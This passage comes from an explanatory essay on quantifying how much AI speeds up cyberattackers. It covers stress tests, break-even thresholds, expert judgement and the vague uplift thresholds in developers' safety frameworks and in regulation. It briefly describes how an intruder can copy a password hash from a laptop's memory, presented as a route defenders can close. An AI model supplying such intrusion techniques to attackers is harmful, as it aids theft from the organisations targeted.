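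The 70% threshold for buying the software lies between the bounds of 50% and 80%, so the bounds alone don't settle the decision. It would be settled if at least 1 hour 43 minutes of the intrusion can't be shortened, because the attackers' chance then can't pass 70%, whatever S is for the rest. The manufacturer could test its own network to find out how long its files take to copy, which is much easier than measuring how fast criminals work with AI.

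A stress test doesn't require an estimate of S. Bank regulators use stress tests to check whether a bank would survive a severe recession, without predicting one. A modeller can likewise choose several speed-ups and check what would fail at each one.

| Speed-up tested | Attackers' chance against a four-hour team | Average response needed to keep the chance at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 2 hours |
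| 4 | 80% | 1 hour |
| 10 | 91% | 24 minutes |

If the manufacturer's managers need an hour to approve disconnecting a server, the last row shows that better detection alone would not be enough. The team can learn this in an afternoon, and it remains true whether or not anyone measures a tenfold speed-up.

Stress tests also draw attention to defences that work regardless of the attacker's speed. MalwareTech notes that the fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, which leaves no time for a human response. It also describes how IT staff who log in to an employee's laptop with a powerful account can leave a password hash, a scrambled form of the password, in the laptop's memory. An intruder can copy the hash and use it in place of the password. IT staff can close that route, whatever the value of S, by no longer using such accounts on ordinary laptops.

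A stress test's weakness is that somebody has to choose how severe to make it. Almost every response team fails at S = 1,000, and a vendor could use that result to justify any product. A test can show that a tenfold speed-up would be disastrous, but not how much to spend on preventing it. For expensive measures, the company has to judge how likely different speed-ups are, even if it decides only that S = 3 is likely enough to be worth guarding against and S = 1,000 isn't.

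Experts can supply such a judgement. Those in the study by Murray and colleagues differed widely in how confident they were about their own uncertainty, so asking several experts is better than asking one, but only if they have different knowledge. If they have all read the same "4x faster" headline, they may agree only because they are repeating it. An interviewer can reduce this problem by asking each expert what evidence their number is based on before showing them anyone else's.

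These methods work best together. A company can use stress tests to find cheap improvements that are worth making at any plausible S, and do the break-even calculation only for expensive ones.

### The danger of waiting

Someone who runs a hospital's network could object that defenders don't have time to be this careful. The models tested in RAND's trial, for instance, were already old when the results were published. If good evidence takes a year to produce, a defender who insists on it will always be relying on information about attackers that is a year out of date.

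Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Aviation and other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on this, because some harms could be irreversible and capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. Most data thefts do less permanent harm than the disasters they have in mind, but an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people before anybody learned from it.

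The objection is right that defenders shouldn't wait for proof, but they can act without believing "4x". Someone who runs a stress test at S = 4 can act on the result without claiming that 4 is the true value or even a likely one. The lopsided version of the break-even test likewise justified a purchase when the chance that S exceeded the threshold was only 21%. A defender who copies the headline figure into the model can no longer tell a precaution from a forecast, or notice when the precaution has become too weak or too expensive.

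Because progress is rapid, the estimate should include a trend. If S is 1.6 now and doubles every year, it will pass 2.33 in about six months. A company that needs nine months to install the software should therefore order it now, even though today's estimate is below the threshold. The doubling time is as uncertain as S itself, so the modeller should test several values.

Acting on a poor figure can also do harm. TechRadar warned that overstating attackers' use of AI could distort priorities. A hospital that relied on the "80% AI-driven" figure might spend its budget on detecting AI-written malware instead of on backups, which would help against any ransomware.

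### Is a rough number better than none?

Murray and colleagues make a good case for using numbers before they are precise. Two experts who call a risk "high" may mean very different things, but if they publish numbers, they can see exactly where they disagree. Nuclear power and aviation gradually moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment, and Murray and colleagues hope that publishing early estimates will lead AI developers to begin the same shift.

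Their numbers are rough but useful, because each comes with a range and a record of how somebody produced it. An undocumented "4x" could be off by 10% or by a factor of five, and the reader can't tell which. Critics can't identify which part of the estimate they disagree with. A modeller who leaves the figure out can still have a number to use. In the Bayesian example, the modeller had 1.3 and a range before the claim arrived, and could explain both.

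A modeller who uses a rough number should keep its range and origin beside it in the spreadsheet. Otherwise, the next person to open the file will see only "4" and may reasonably assume somebody checked it.

### Thresholds that set no amount

The same problem arises when AI developers decide whether a model is safe to release. Many have published frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model passes some level of danger. A typical concern is uplift, and a developer might promise to act if its model gave attackers "material uplift". That phrase sets no amount, so the developer could call RAND's speed-up of 1.4 for technical people material or immaterial without breaking its promise.

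Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The assessment, from December 2025, covers what the developers wrote, which may differ from what they do. Some may also have reasons to stay vague, since nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well.

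Writing "S above 2" into a framework would help only partly, because the developer would also have to name the people, task and baseline. Even then, the harm from a speed-up would depend on what else limits the attackers. Stelling and colleagues want developers to state the greatest probability and severity of harm they will accept, and then use risk modelling to find the measurable threshold that keeps a model within those limits.

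A developer also has to decide how sure it must be that a threshold has been crossed before it acts. Suppose its framework requires stronger safeguards when S for a certain kind of attack exceeds 2.33. If the developer acts on a 10% chance of this, the initial belief in the Bayesian example is enough. If it acts only above 50%, it needs something like the documented study. If the framework gives the threshold without the required confidence, the developer has to choose that confidence after the evidence is in, when a release date may depend on the choice.

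The burden of proof should differ between developers and defenders. A defender such as a manufacturer can't measure how much a new model helps criminals, so it has to rely on estimated ranges and stress tests. A developer can pay for a trial before release. If it hasn't, it is partly responsible for the lack of a documented speed-up and shouldn't treat that lack as evidence that the speed-up is small.

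Regulators increasingly rely on developers' risk frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The version published in July 2025 calls for signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, and allows verbal or numerical estimates. This flexibility is sensible while the numbers are poor, because requiring a single figure would encourage developers to produce one such as "4x" from the same evidence as everyone else. But a verbal estimate needs a documented basis just as much, since a rating such as "moderate" is even harder to check than a multiplier.

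California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to act at a stated level of expected harm than a promise to act on "material uplift", because the developer can dispute what "material" means. Unless regulators ask developers to state amounts, the law may expose the most precise developers to the greatest risk of a fine.
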